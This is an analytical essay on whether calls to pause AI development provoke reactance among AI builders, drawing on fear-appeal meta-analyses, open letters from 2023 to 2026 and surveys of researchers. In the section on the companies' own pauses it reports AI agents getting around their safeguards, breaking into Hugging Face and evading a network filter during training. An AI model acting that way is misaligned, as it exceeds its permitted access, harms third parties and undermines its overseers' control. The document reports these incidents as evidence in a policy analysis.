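Two larger meta-analyses had results more favourable to fear appeals. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, compared frightening messages with milder messages or none, and pooled the effects on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, made similar comparisons for intentions and behaviour only, and distinguished information about whether an action works from information about whether people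 can do it.

| Meta-analysis | Evidence pooled | Result (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Witte and Allen | Information about response efficacy: 24 results for intentions, 12 for behaviour | 0.34 for intentions, 0.26 for behaviour |
| Peters and colleagues | 6 experiments that measured behaviour | 0.31 for high fear with high rather than low efficacy |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | 248 samples, 27,372 people | 0.29 overall; 0.43 with an efficacy statement, 0.21 without |
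| Bigsby and Albarracín | 158 comparisons, 19,736 people | 0.31 overall; 0.35 with positive response-efficacy information, 0.18 without |

The figures for Witte and Allen and for Peters and colleagues come from Bigsby and Albarracín's summary of earlier work. An overall effect of 0.29 is roughly three times the 0.09 loss that forceful wording might cause. If the health results carried over to AI, a frightening call for a pause could gain more support from its warning than it lost through its tone.

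Tannenbaum and colleagues found little support for the curvilinear theory. In the 21 samples that allowed a direct comparison, high-fear messages were about as persuasive as moderate-fear ones (d = −0.05). But the confidence interval ran from −0.34 to 0.24, so high-fear messages could still be noticeably less or more persuasive.

Tannenbaum and colleagues also concluded that no known circumstances cause fear appeals to backfire. That conclusion is about averages, and some individual samples had strongly negative effects, such as −1.57 among 52 smokers in a 1966 study. Small samples produce some extreme results by chance, but chance alone can't explain most of the variation they found. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes another apparent failure, in which Nyhan and colleagues showed people pictures of sick children to encourage vaccination but strengthened the false belief that vaccines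 cause autism.

Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers measured. Peters and colleagues looked only at behaviour, which is harder to change than an opinion. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a systematic review of 54 articles, found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and it found no difference in tetanus vaccination between people shown a flipchart with a fear appeal and people shown one without.

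Another source of disagreement is what counts as low efficacy. People may already believe a remedy works even if the message does not mention efficacy. Most drivers know that seat belts work, for example, so a frightening film about crashes does not need to mention it. Witte and Allen noted that people fall back on experience and existing beliefs when a message gives no information about efficacy. The positive effect of 0.21 for messages without an efficacy statement is therefore weak evidence that fear works on people who think the remedy is useless. A pause call that does not mention efficacy would leave Ruth with her existing doubts.

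An experiment by Wong and Cappella, which Tannenbaum and colleagues included, made this comparison more directly. Frightening anti-smoking messages strengthened intentions by 0.81 standard deviations among 278 people who also read a strong case for efficacy. Among 277 people who read a weak case, the effect was −0.01, so the frightening messages did not persuade them but did not backfire either.

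Some of Bigsby and Albarracín's results fit poorly with Witte's model, under which frightening messages that cast doubt on the recommended action should have no effect or a negative one. These messages had a positive average effect of 0.23, although this came from only 17 comparisons. Bigsby and Albarracín suggest that the frightening messages may have been more persuasive than the comparison messages in other ways.

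They also found that information about self-efficacy made no clear difference, with average effects of 0.29 when messages included it and 0.31 when they did not. A smaller analysis covered 19 comparisons in which experimenters varied the efficacy information within frightening messages. Response-efficacy information alone improved intentions and behaviour by 0.73, and both kinds together by 0.81, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But only one study had varied self-efficacy separately, so it is too early to say that it does not matter.

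The two large meta-analyses are not independent, because Dolores Albarracín worked on both and the later one reused 54% of the earlier one's sample. The six experiments by Peters and colleagues test Witte's central claim more directly, but they are too few to settle it. There is fairly good evidence that response efficacy makes fear more persuasive, but much weaker evidence that low efficacy turns fear into denial.

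### How far the results apply to AI builders

In Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis of fear appeals, 80% of the messages concerned health, and about half of the samples consisted of 18- to 22-year-olds. Fear appeals about cancer had an average effect of 0.55, while those about environmental or social problems averaged 0.06 across 11 comparisons with 2,228 people.

A pause call is more like an environmental appeal than advice about cancer screening, because one person's sacrifice does little unless others join in. This low response efficacy might explain why environmental appeals had so little effect. Bigsby and Albarracín did not test this, and studies on different topics also differ in other ways. Still, 0.06 may be a better starting estimate of a pause call's effect than 0.31.

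Expertise may also weaken fear appeals. Bigsby and Albarracín describe a 2008 study by Nabi and colleagues in which men who considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic were persuaded more by efficacy information alone than by a strong or weak fear appeal. Women who considered themselves knowledgeable responded about equally to the fear and efficacy messages. Many AI builders are men who know the technology in detail, so a frightening account of it may add little to what they already believe.

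Pause calls also ask people to give up work they may be proud of. Tannenbaum and colleagues separately analysed messages that mentioned death and asked people to give up something that supported their self-esteem, such as tanning. The average effect in these 18 samples was −0.11, the only negative average among the types of message, behaviour and audience they compared. The confidence interval ran from −0.41 to 0.18, so the true effect may be zero or positive. Telling AI researchers "Your life's work could kill everyone" would belong to this category, though a career in AI research is a different source of pride from a tan.

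### Why fear and reactance are easy to confuse

Ruth would fear what AI might do to her and other people, and she would feel reactance because someone seems to be taking away her choices. A warning that asked nothing of her could frighten her without threatening any freedom, while an unexplained order to stop could anger her without frightening her.

Fear and reactance are harder to distinguish by their effects. Janis and Feshbach thought that frightened people might attack the communicator, and in Brehm's theory this is also one way to restore a threatened freedom. Some researchers combine the two processes. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative*, for example, describes fear control as something people achieve through reactance.

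These two explanations are worth separating because they can lead to opposite predictions. If Ruth dismisses the danger because she sees no way out, a credible plan for all companies to stop together should make her less dismissive. If she is defending her freedom to train models, the same plan might provoke her more, because a restriction that could happen threatens that freedom more than one that has no chance.

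The same frightening warning can both persuade people and provoke denial. In *Effects of Fear and Humor Appeals in Public Service Announcements*, Alhabash, Dong and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned American online workers to see either three frightening or three humorous advertisements about the dangers of buying medicines through social media. They excluded 272 people whose written answers seemed unreliable and analysed the remaining 730 people's answers, which included ratings on seven-point scales.

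| Average rating | Frightening advertisements | Humorous advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| How scary the advertisement was | 4.97 | 4.04 |
| Perceived threat to freedom | 4.80 | 4.22 |
| Anger | 4.46 | 3.95 |
| Intention to like, share or comment | 5.15 | 4.67 |
| Intention to buy medicines through social media | 4.60 | 4.22 |

The differences were about d = 0.34 for perceived threat to freedom and d = 0.27 for anger. Both differences were larger among people who already considered counterfeit medicines risky, so agreeing with a warning does not seem to prevent annoyance at it. The difference in buying intentions was in the direction of a boomerang effect but was not statistically significant.

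The experiment had no control group, so the frightening advertisements may have increased reactance or the humorous ones may have reduced it. Participants also rated how scary the advertisements were, which may differ from how frightened they felt. The results suggest that campaigners should be careful about measuring success by popularity. People were more willing to share the frightening advertisements even though they found them more controlling, and a call for a pause could similarly spread widely while irritating many of its readers.

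Alhabash and colleagues also cite a study by Dillard, Kim and Li, who estimated that frightening messages supporting policies against sugary drinks would have been 17% more persuasive without reactance. By that estimate, the messages kept most of their persuasive effect despite the reactance.

### What a test of AI warnings on the public found

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested warnings about AI on 1,063 people in the United States in October 2025. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk, including human extinction. Each participant saw 15 random sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling message in each set. The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition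 or contacting a local representative.

Messages about jobs did best, and messages about children also did well. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, although it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. The first seems unlikely to be the full explanation, because weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind, yet messages about them did moderately well. The researchers base it on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and their view of the world. But Tannenbaum and colleagues tested several of the theory's predictions about fear appeals and found no clear support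 for them.

Lack of personal experience fits the ranking better, since most people can easily imagine losing a job. This explanation also doesn't require people to be in denial. Trippenbach and colleagues report polls in which around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, so many people may believe in the danger but care more about something closer to their everyday lives.

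The test can't show whether the extinction messages failed to persuade anyone. Participants had to pick a least compelling message even if all four persuaded them, and there was no comparison group that saw no messages. Each theme had only three messages, so a single poor one could also change the result. The mental health average, for example, was considerably lower because of one message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real.

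We can learn even less from it about AI builders. The researchers did not report results for them separately, and a random sample of 1,063 Americans would contain very few. They asked people about taking political action, whereas builders who heed a pause call must stop their own work. Someone who fears for her job can sign a petition against AI without giving up much, but Ruth builds AI for a living. The researchers also did not measure fear, efficacy or freedom threat, so we can't use the ranking to distinguish fear control from reactance or simple lack of interest.

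Builders might find the danger easier to relate to than the public does, because they work with AI systems every day. Trippenbach and colleagues note that warnings of mortal danger first moved people in the AI safety community, whom they consider unusual in this respect. Some builders probably belong to that community, and an extinction warning could affect them more than a warning about jobs. Others may have heard extinction warnings for years and concluded that they were wrong.

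## How have AI builders responded to calls to pause since 2023?

In 2023 a nonprofit asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Several prominent builders rejected or criticised the request, and the companies largely ignored it. Many builders supported later appeals that asked for less or came from other builders. Reactance theory predicts roughly this pattern, but the same pattern could appear if builders calmly judged each request on its merits. Builders also had more reason to worry about AI in 2026 than in 2023.

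### Five appeals compared

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, organised two of the five appeals below. The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, organised one, and AI builders wrote the two most recent.

| Appeal | What it asked for | Typical wording | How builders replied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause letter, March 2023 (Future of Life Institute) | No training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | "all AI labs", "immediately" | A few signed, but several prominent builders rejected or criticised it |
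| Extinction statement, May 2023 (Center for AI Safety) | Treating extinction risk from AI as a global priority | "should be" | The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 (Future of Life Institute) | A ban until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it | "prohibition" | Little evidence either way |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 (employees of frontier companies) | American government support for developing the tools to slow AI development | "We request" | Over 1,300 employees signed |
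| "We Must Pace the Frontier", September 2026 (Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic) | Slower progress, outside evaluators and coordination between companies and countries | "We must slow" | The heads of several rival companies agreed, but Meta's objected |

### The six-month letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) uses controlling language. The institute wanted every lab to stop at once and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not. It also wrote that decisions about AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". This phrase belittles some of the people whose cooperation the institute needed, and the insult may have mattered as much as the demand. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, it was a personal insult that produced a boomerang effect.

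Other parts of the letter should have reduced reactance. The institute explained its reasons, set a minimum period of only six months and said that it did not want to halt AI development in general. It also quoted OpenAI's view that the most advanced developers might at some point need to limit how fast they increase the computing power behind new models, and added, "That point is now." An OpenAI employee could have read this as respect for the company's reasoning or as an attempt to use the company's words against it.

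The Future of Life Institute said in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the leading labs probably wanted a pause themselves but felt competitive pressure to continue. It said a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure.

Some AI builders signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. Fortune (2023) lists Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI, and Connor Leahy, who ran a lab called Conjecture. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, also signed. So did Elon Musk, who now leads a company that competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that signing is weak evidence of what someone will go on to build.

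The heads of the largest labs were cooler. Sundar Pichai of Google would not commit to the idea (Mollman, 2023). Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with parts of the letter but said that it "lacked technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Business Today's *Sam Altman reacts to Elon Musk and other tech experts' letter* (2023). Neither reply sounds angry, but executives choose their public words carefully, so they may still have been irritated.

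People who were not building AI also attacked the letter. Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023) reported that the linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of the industry, called it "dripping with #AIHype". She and other critics thought that talk of a distant catastrophe distracted people from harms that AI was already causing, such as biased recommendations. A pause would not have restricted Bender's work, so reactance is unlikely to explain her hostility. Some builders may also have rejected the letter for reasons other than reactance.

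### Why people signed it

Many of the signatories agreed with the critics that a pause was unrealistic. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories, heard back from 37 and spoke to 21 of them. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anyone who signed expected one. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter.

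The signatories signed mainly because they thought AI was developing too fast and wanted developers, regulators or the public to take notice. Many sympathised with the developers and blamed competition for the pace. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, hoped the letter would give companies "some cover" for being cautious. He believed the companies had slowed down since, but admitted that nobody could know. Perilli was less hopeful. He thought people with a once-in-a-lifetime chance to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task, would not let researchers or ethicists stop them.

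Builders may therefore have read the letter as a harsher demand than many signatories intended. If Ruth, the hypothetical engineer, saw thousands of names below the words "immediately pause", she could reasonably conclude that thousands of people wanted her to stop work that week. Many of the signatories Struckman and Kupiec reached would have been content with a warning, but Ruth wouldn't have known that.

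The interviews have limits. Struckman and Kupiec wrote the paper for a university course, and it has not been peer reviewed. They deliberately emailed nearly every early signatory connected with their own university, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. About three-quarters of the people they contacted did not contribute. The interviews also took place after critics had publicly called the pause unrealistic, so some signatories may have understated how much they had expected from it.

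### Freedom, feasibility and disbelief

Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, explained their opposition to the letter at greater length than most. *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause* transcribes their online conversation about it from April 2023.

LeCun made the clearest appeal to freedom. He said that delaying research looked to him like "a new wave of obscurantism", and asked why anyone would want to slow the progress of knowledge. He compared the pause to resistance to the printing press. He said that the Catholic Church had feared printing would destroy society, and that the Ottoman Empire had stopped it and become an intellectual backwater. He was willing to let governments regulate products but not research.

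This distinction weakens his case against the letter. LeCun also said that OpenAI had become a product company and that its work on GPT-4 was not research. The pause would have covered models more powerful than GPT-4, so by his own description it would have applied at least partly to product development, which he thought governments could regulate.

Ng put more weight on feasibility. He thought that competing labs and countries would not slow down voluntarily, and that a government ban would be worse than no pause. Fortune's *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (2023) quotes the investor Daniel Petre making a similar point about China and Russia. The Future of Life Institute replied that six months was too short for other countries to catch up.

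Ng also doubted that a pause would achieve anything, a view that researchers on fear appeals would call low perceived response efficacy. He argued that six months would make little difference if AGI was 30 to 50 years away. He thought a pause would also do harm by delaying useful applications in education and health care.

Ng and LeCun both disbelieved the more extreme warnings. Ng thought it implausible that AI would escape human control "for decades or maybe centuries". LeCun said that AI systems would not want to dominate people unless someone designed them to. He thought it premature to discuss the safety of human-level AI before anyone knew how to build it, and compared this to designing seatbelts for a car that doesn't exist.

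Denying a danger can be a way to restore a freedom, but LeCun held this view long before the letter. He mentioned "Don't Fear the Terminator", an article he had written with the neuroscientist Tony Zador four years earlier, which made the same argument about the desire to dominate. The letter therefore can't have caused his view, although it might have strengthened it.

Ng's objections also support one another. Someone who thinks the danger is decades away will tend to think that a six-month pause is useless and its drawbacks unjustified. If Ng became convinced that the danger was close, he would have to rethink most of his case. LeCun's defence of research depends less on the danger. When an audience member asked what would justify a pause, he said that real harm in a small trial would be a reason to stop deploying that product, but not to ban AI research. This could be a considered principle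 about science, and we can't tell from the transcript whether irritation at the letter strengthened it.

Ng supported some requests, favouring more research on AI safety and perhaps more transparency and auditing. But he chose these himself, and they would have left him and other builders free to continue training models.

### A frightening statement with no request to stop

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that was more frightening than the six-month letter but did not call for a halt to AI development. Its single sentence compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, signed it. Meyer (2023) noted in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* that many of the leading signatories had not signed the earlier letter.

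Altman's two responses are probably the closest thing on record to a controlled comparison, because AI had little time to become more capable between them. In April he criticised the letter asking for a pause. In May he signed the statement about extinction, which is evidence against the idea that he was simply avoiding a frightening subject. He apparently objected to something about the requested pause.

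By contrast, Bender rejected both. She responded to the May statement by urging people to worry about the harm companies were doing "in the name of 'A.I.'" rather than about Skynet, the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films. She objected to the warning itself, so removing the demand to stop could not satisfy her.

Altman may have felt that the letter threatened his freedom, or he may just have thought that a pause was a poor way to address a real danger. Signing the second statement required very little of him. Meyer suggested that the statement's lack of detail attracted industry leaders because it made their technology sound powerful without limiting their future options. If so, Altman could have made both choices out of self-interest, without any irritation at the letter.

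The wording explains other people's choices less well. Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed the demanding letter but not the mild statement. Nobody from Meta signed the statement either, although it restricted nothing that Meta did. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, signed it after leaving Google, where he had held back from criticising any company. His departure is a simpler explanation for his signature than the statement's wording.

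The statement's brevity may also have helped. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said people might object to small details in a longer text. The six-month letter contained a deadline, a threat of government action, a list of proposed regulations and some criticism of technology leaders. A builder who disliked any of these had a reason not to sign.

### The call to prohibit superintelligence

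The Future of Life Institute made a much stronger demand in October 2025, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably and the public strongly supported it. More than 800 people had signed the call when Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* appeared, and the institute later counted over 134,000 signatures.

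The first signatories included Bengio, Hinton and Wozniak, as well as the entrepreneur Richard Branson, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the musician will.i.am. If similarity between communicator and audience reduces reactance, as Silvia found, Branson, Bannon and will.i.am were unlikely to reassure AI developers. Their involvement may have helped in other ways, such as by showing politicians that the ban had support on both left and right.

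There is too little evidence of how builders replied to the call to pause to test Brehm's view that people resist temporary restrictions less than open-ended ones. Builders who stayed silent may have agreed with the call, expected nothing to come of it, or preferred not to give it more publicity.

### When builders made the appeal

In June 2026, Anthropic argued that the world should be able to slow or temporarily halt work on the most capable models, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

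In July 2026, employees of several frontier companies warned in *Pacing the Frontier* that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control it. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need.

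By late July, 1,171 employees had signed, and the total later passed 1,300. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, several of Anthropic's founders and a vice-president at Google. This is direct evidence that many builders wanted the means to slow down. We can't infer what most builders wanted, because we don't know how many saw the statement and declined to sign. We also can't assume that every signatory would support using the tools.

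The request removed no existing freedom, and in Brehm's terms it may have offered a new one. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". A builder who agrees with him may feel that stopping is not a real choice now. It would become one if all the companies had a reliable way to slow down together.

The Future of Life Institute had said in 2023 that the labs would like to pause but felt unable to do it alone. The employees likewise wrote that competition kept each company and country from slowing down by itself. But many of them may have changed their minds since 2023, so their views in 2026 don't show that the institute was right about the labs at the time.

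The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* reports that Amodei wrote in September, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He proposed that companies give independent evaluators employee-like access, that the leading developers coordinate, and that countries cooperate. He wanted safety work to catch up while AI development continued.

Altman agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators on similar terms. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also expressed support, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Rivals agreed despite the word "must", which may have sounded less controlling because Amodei wrote "we" and included his own company.

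Agreeing with Amodei committed nobody to much. Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* reports that Altman said "pacing" did not mean "stopping", and that development should be slower than it otherwise could be. Nobody outside OpenAI can easily check how fast it would otherwise have gone. The promise about evaluators is more concrete, but a company can keep it without delaying any models.

Mark Zuckerberg, who heads Meta, opposed an industry-wide slowdown. He argued that companies already had strong incentives to make their systems safe, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse agent over safety concerns without demanding that rivals do the same. He was partly defending each company's freedom to decide for itself, but he was also making a claim about incentives, and whether that claim is true doesn't depend on how he felt about Amodei's essay.

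Not all of Meta's staff shared his confidence. Its chief scientist had signed the July statement. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in late November Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that people could lose control of superintelligence and that the whole industry probably needed to change course.

### The companies' own pauses

Some companies had already stopped part of their work. During a test in July, OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, got around their safeguards and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training of its latest models for about two weeks. It also put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour. At the end of August, Anthropic announced that it had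 paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI went further in September, after another agent got around a network filter during training. The Press Trust of India reported that the company would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with tools.

These pauses are closer to what the Future of Life Institute wanted in 2023 than anything builders did at the time, but the differences are still large. Each company decided what to stop and when to start again, whereas the institute had asked for a pause that outsiders could verify and that included all the key developers.

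A reactance theorist would expect executives to accept a pause more easily if they chose it themselves, since nobody is taking the decision away from them. But a company whose agents have just broken into another firm has an obvious reason to stop, with or without campaigners' calls. We also don't know how the companies' engineers felt. For someone like Ruth, an order from her managers could threaten her freedom as much as an outside demand.

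### Signs of restoration

In Brehm's theory, people may try to restore a threatened freedom by defying the demand or attacking its source, among other ways. AI builders' public responses to calls to pause seem to include both, but it is hard to attribute any example to reactance.

Companies continued to train more powerful models after the March 2023 open letter on pausing AI, as they had already planned to. This would count as defiance only if the letter had made them more determined, and no company seems to have said that it sped up in response. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued that the United States should accelerate AI development instead of pausing it. But Fortune describes the think tank as reliably favourable to large technology companies, so it would probably have opposed a slowdown anyway.

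Ng is a better example of resistance that grew after the letter. In *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, an April 2023 message to his newsletter's readers, he called the proposal "a wake-up call" and urged them to stand up for a realistic view of AI. By his own account, the letter made him want to campaign. This resembles the link between reactance and activism in the vaccination experiment described earlier.

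However, Ng said he was responding to the attention the proposal had received. He thought "AI doomsayers" had told a more successful story than optimists had. People in politics often campaign harder when their opponents gain ground, even when no one has threatened their freedom. Ng also gave no sign that he had become more opposed to a pause, so his response is weak evidence of a boomerang effect.

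By March 2026 Ng was questioning his opponents' motives more directly. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he accused an "anti-AI coalition" of manoeuvring to find arguments that would slow AI down. He said he respected people who sincerely feared extinction, though he disagreed with them, but he objected to organisations that survey the public to find out which messages will turn people against AI. Trippenbach and colleagues had tested warnings about AI in a similar way five months earlier, so Ng was objecting to a real practice. His criticism could be fair even if attacking the source could also be a way to restore freedom.

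In 2026, the harshest attacks on the motives of those calling for a slowdown came from investors rather than people who train models. Michael Burry called the September appeals "self-serving" because slower development would protect the leading companies from competitors. David Sacks, a technology investor who advised President Trump on AI until March 2026, told Anthropic and OpenAI that they could simply agree not to build superintelligence.

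Sacks's hostility also began more than a year before Amodei published his essay, so the essay can't have caused it. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring profile, quotes him questioning Anthropic's "agenda" in May 2025. That October he accused the company of "fear-mongering" to get regulations that would favour it. He may, however, have felt that earlier proposals threatened the industry's freedom.

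### Appeals to freedom

Opponents of AI restrictions have often appealed to freedom as a principle. In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", in which he argued that slowing AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. In 2025 Montana passed a "right to compute" law, which limits the state's power to restrict people's private use of computers for lawful purposes. Neither was a direct reply to one of the five appeals, and the actions of an investor and a legislature are weak evidence of how builders feel. But they show that people who dislike restrictions on AI can draw on an existing language of rights.

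Max Hodak raised the subject of surveillance in response to a specific call for a pause. In November 2026 he appeared at a New York conference with Hendrycks, who called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hendrycks had previously favoured narrow technical rules. He said that companies had blocked them for years and that a "more blunt intervention" was now necessary. His proposal exempted specialised models such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and allowed companies to keep selling access to their existing models.

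Hodak replied that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". He co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink and now runs another company in the same field, so a pause on the largest AI models would restrict his work much less than OpenAI's. He was appealing to freedom, but also making a claim about enforcement. Governments might need to monitor a few large data centres or millions of ordinary computers, depending on how much computing power a dangerous model requires. Whether the proposal made Hodak angry has no bearing on whether his claim is correct.

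Sacks used similar language that month, after Democrats won control of Congress. He predicted they would create a federal department to approve new models, leading to "a surveillance and censorship state". Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) also describes a plan by Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected senator from Michigan, for an agency that could order a pause.

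Based on Laurin and colleagues' research, we would expect strong resistance at this point, because restrictions had become more likely but were still avoidable. But we would also expect it from ordinary party politics, since Sacks had worked for a Republican president and was describing his opponents' plans.

### Why we can't isolate the effect of wording

The 2023 and 2026 requests differed in substance as well as politeness, so wording alone may not explain why builders rejected the first and accepted the second. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute wanted companies to "immediately pause" training certain models. In July 2026 the employees wrote "we request" and wanted a government to help develop tools. An engineer who opposed a pause could support those tools, however the request was worded.

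The appeals also came from different groups. Nonprofits organised the two that asked developers to stop, while builders wrote the two that asked for tools or a slower pace. None of the five cases was a polite request from builders for an immediate stop or a blunt demand from outsiders for better tools, so we can't tell whether builders cared more about who was asking or what they were asking for.

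AI had also become much more capable. Amodei said that the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. A builder who opposed a pause in 2023 and supported slower development in 2026 could have applied the same standard to different evidence. Amodei has an interest in making his company's past decisions look consistent, but other people could also see the change in capabilities.

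The effect of the break-in at Hugging Face is especially hard to separate from that of the later appeals. The employees' statement followed the disclosure that OpenAI's agents were responsible, and NDTV's *What Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk Have Said About AI* reports that Amodei cited the incident as a reason to slow down. The break-in was a real harm by the distinction LeCun drew in 2023 between real and imagined harms. It could have increased support for slower development even if campaigners had repeated their 2023 letter word for word.

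The record is also biased towards people with something to gain from speaking publicly. Executives know that investors, regulators and competitors will read what they write, and NDTV notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his essay. Commercial interest could affect both support for a slowdown and opposition to it. Most engineers never reply to open letters, so their views are more likely to appear in surveys and interviews than in public arguments between company heads.

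## What do studies of AI researchers themselves show?

About as many AI researchers want slower AI progress as want faster progress. Giving them warnings to read, or discussing the dangers with them at length, has not produced an obvious backlash. But none of these studies measured reactance, and they probably included few employees of the companies a pause would affect most.

### What speed researchers want

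AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) had 2,778 participants. The group collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. It asked researchers which global speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. The answers split almost evenly between faster, slower and the current speed, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

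Three other surveys included similar questions. A team at University College London surveyed 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024, as Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) describes. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field asked 111 academics, engineers and safety researchers when people should build AGI. The online publication Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026, and the Romanian site Playtech reported the results in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

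| Survey | Participants | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| UCL, summer 2024 | 4,260 | About 40% said developers should not build AI as quickly as possible; 29% said they should |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 | 34% faster progress, 29% the current speed, 34% slower |
| Field, published January 2025 | 111 | AGI as fast as possible 23%, soon 28%, eventually but not soon 42%, never 7% |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | 103 | Nearly 40% wanted slower development of the most advanced systems |

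In a survey reported in November 2026, more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). This may be the Cybernews survey. If it is, at least a tenth wanted development to stop altogether, since only about 40% wanted it slowed. The survey can't show that support for slowing down has grown since 2024, because the questions differed and the margin of error on a figure of 40% would be nearly 10 percentage points either way in a random sample of 103 people.

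None of these answers shows what a respondent thinks of a pause. Someone who rejects developing AI "as quickly as possible" may be content with the present speed. Respondents who would feel more optimistic if progress were slower may still think a pause is unenforceable, or that only careful companies would obey it. Field's participants who chose "eventually, but not soon" could have been willing to accept a pause or just expected AGI to take a long time.

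The AI Impacts survey also found that 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly lasting and severe loss of human power, but only 34% preferred slower progress. If the same people answered both questions, at least 17% saw a substantial danger but didn't choose slower progress. They might have reasons other than irritation at campaigners, such as thinking that slowing down would not help, that the benefits of AI justify the risk, or that the danger is too distant to affect the next five years.

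Researchers also worry more about other dangers. The UCL survey team asked "What worries you most about AI?", according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. Only 3% named existential risk, according to Portfolio. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% had substantial or extreme concern about AI making false information easier to spread, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Calls for a pause that cite extinction therefore focus on a danger that many researchers take seriously but few consider the most pressing.

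The share of researchers who preferred "much slower" progress rose from 5% in the 2023 survey to 9% in the 2024 survey, and campaigners were calling for a pause throughout this period. If their calls had caused a widespread boomerang effect, we might expect this share to have fallen. This is only weak evidence against a boomerang, because AI also became more capable and different researchers may have answered each time. Pause calls could have made some researchers more opposed while new evidence made others more worried.

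The AI Impacts survey also represents academic researchers better than AI builders as a whole. The group emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading venues in 2023, so someone like Ruth, the hypothetical engineer, might never receive one. It received 2,052 responses, and 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. Its researchers think the sample probably underrepresents employees of frontier companies, because those companies now publish less in those venues.

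### Which warnings researchers like

In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns, who both supported work on AI safety, tested several introductions to the subject on machine-learning researchers. They chose authors at random from three major conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR), and 28 took part. The participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they liked each introduction, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

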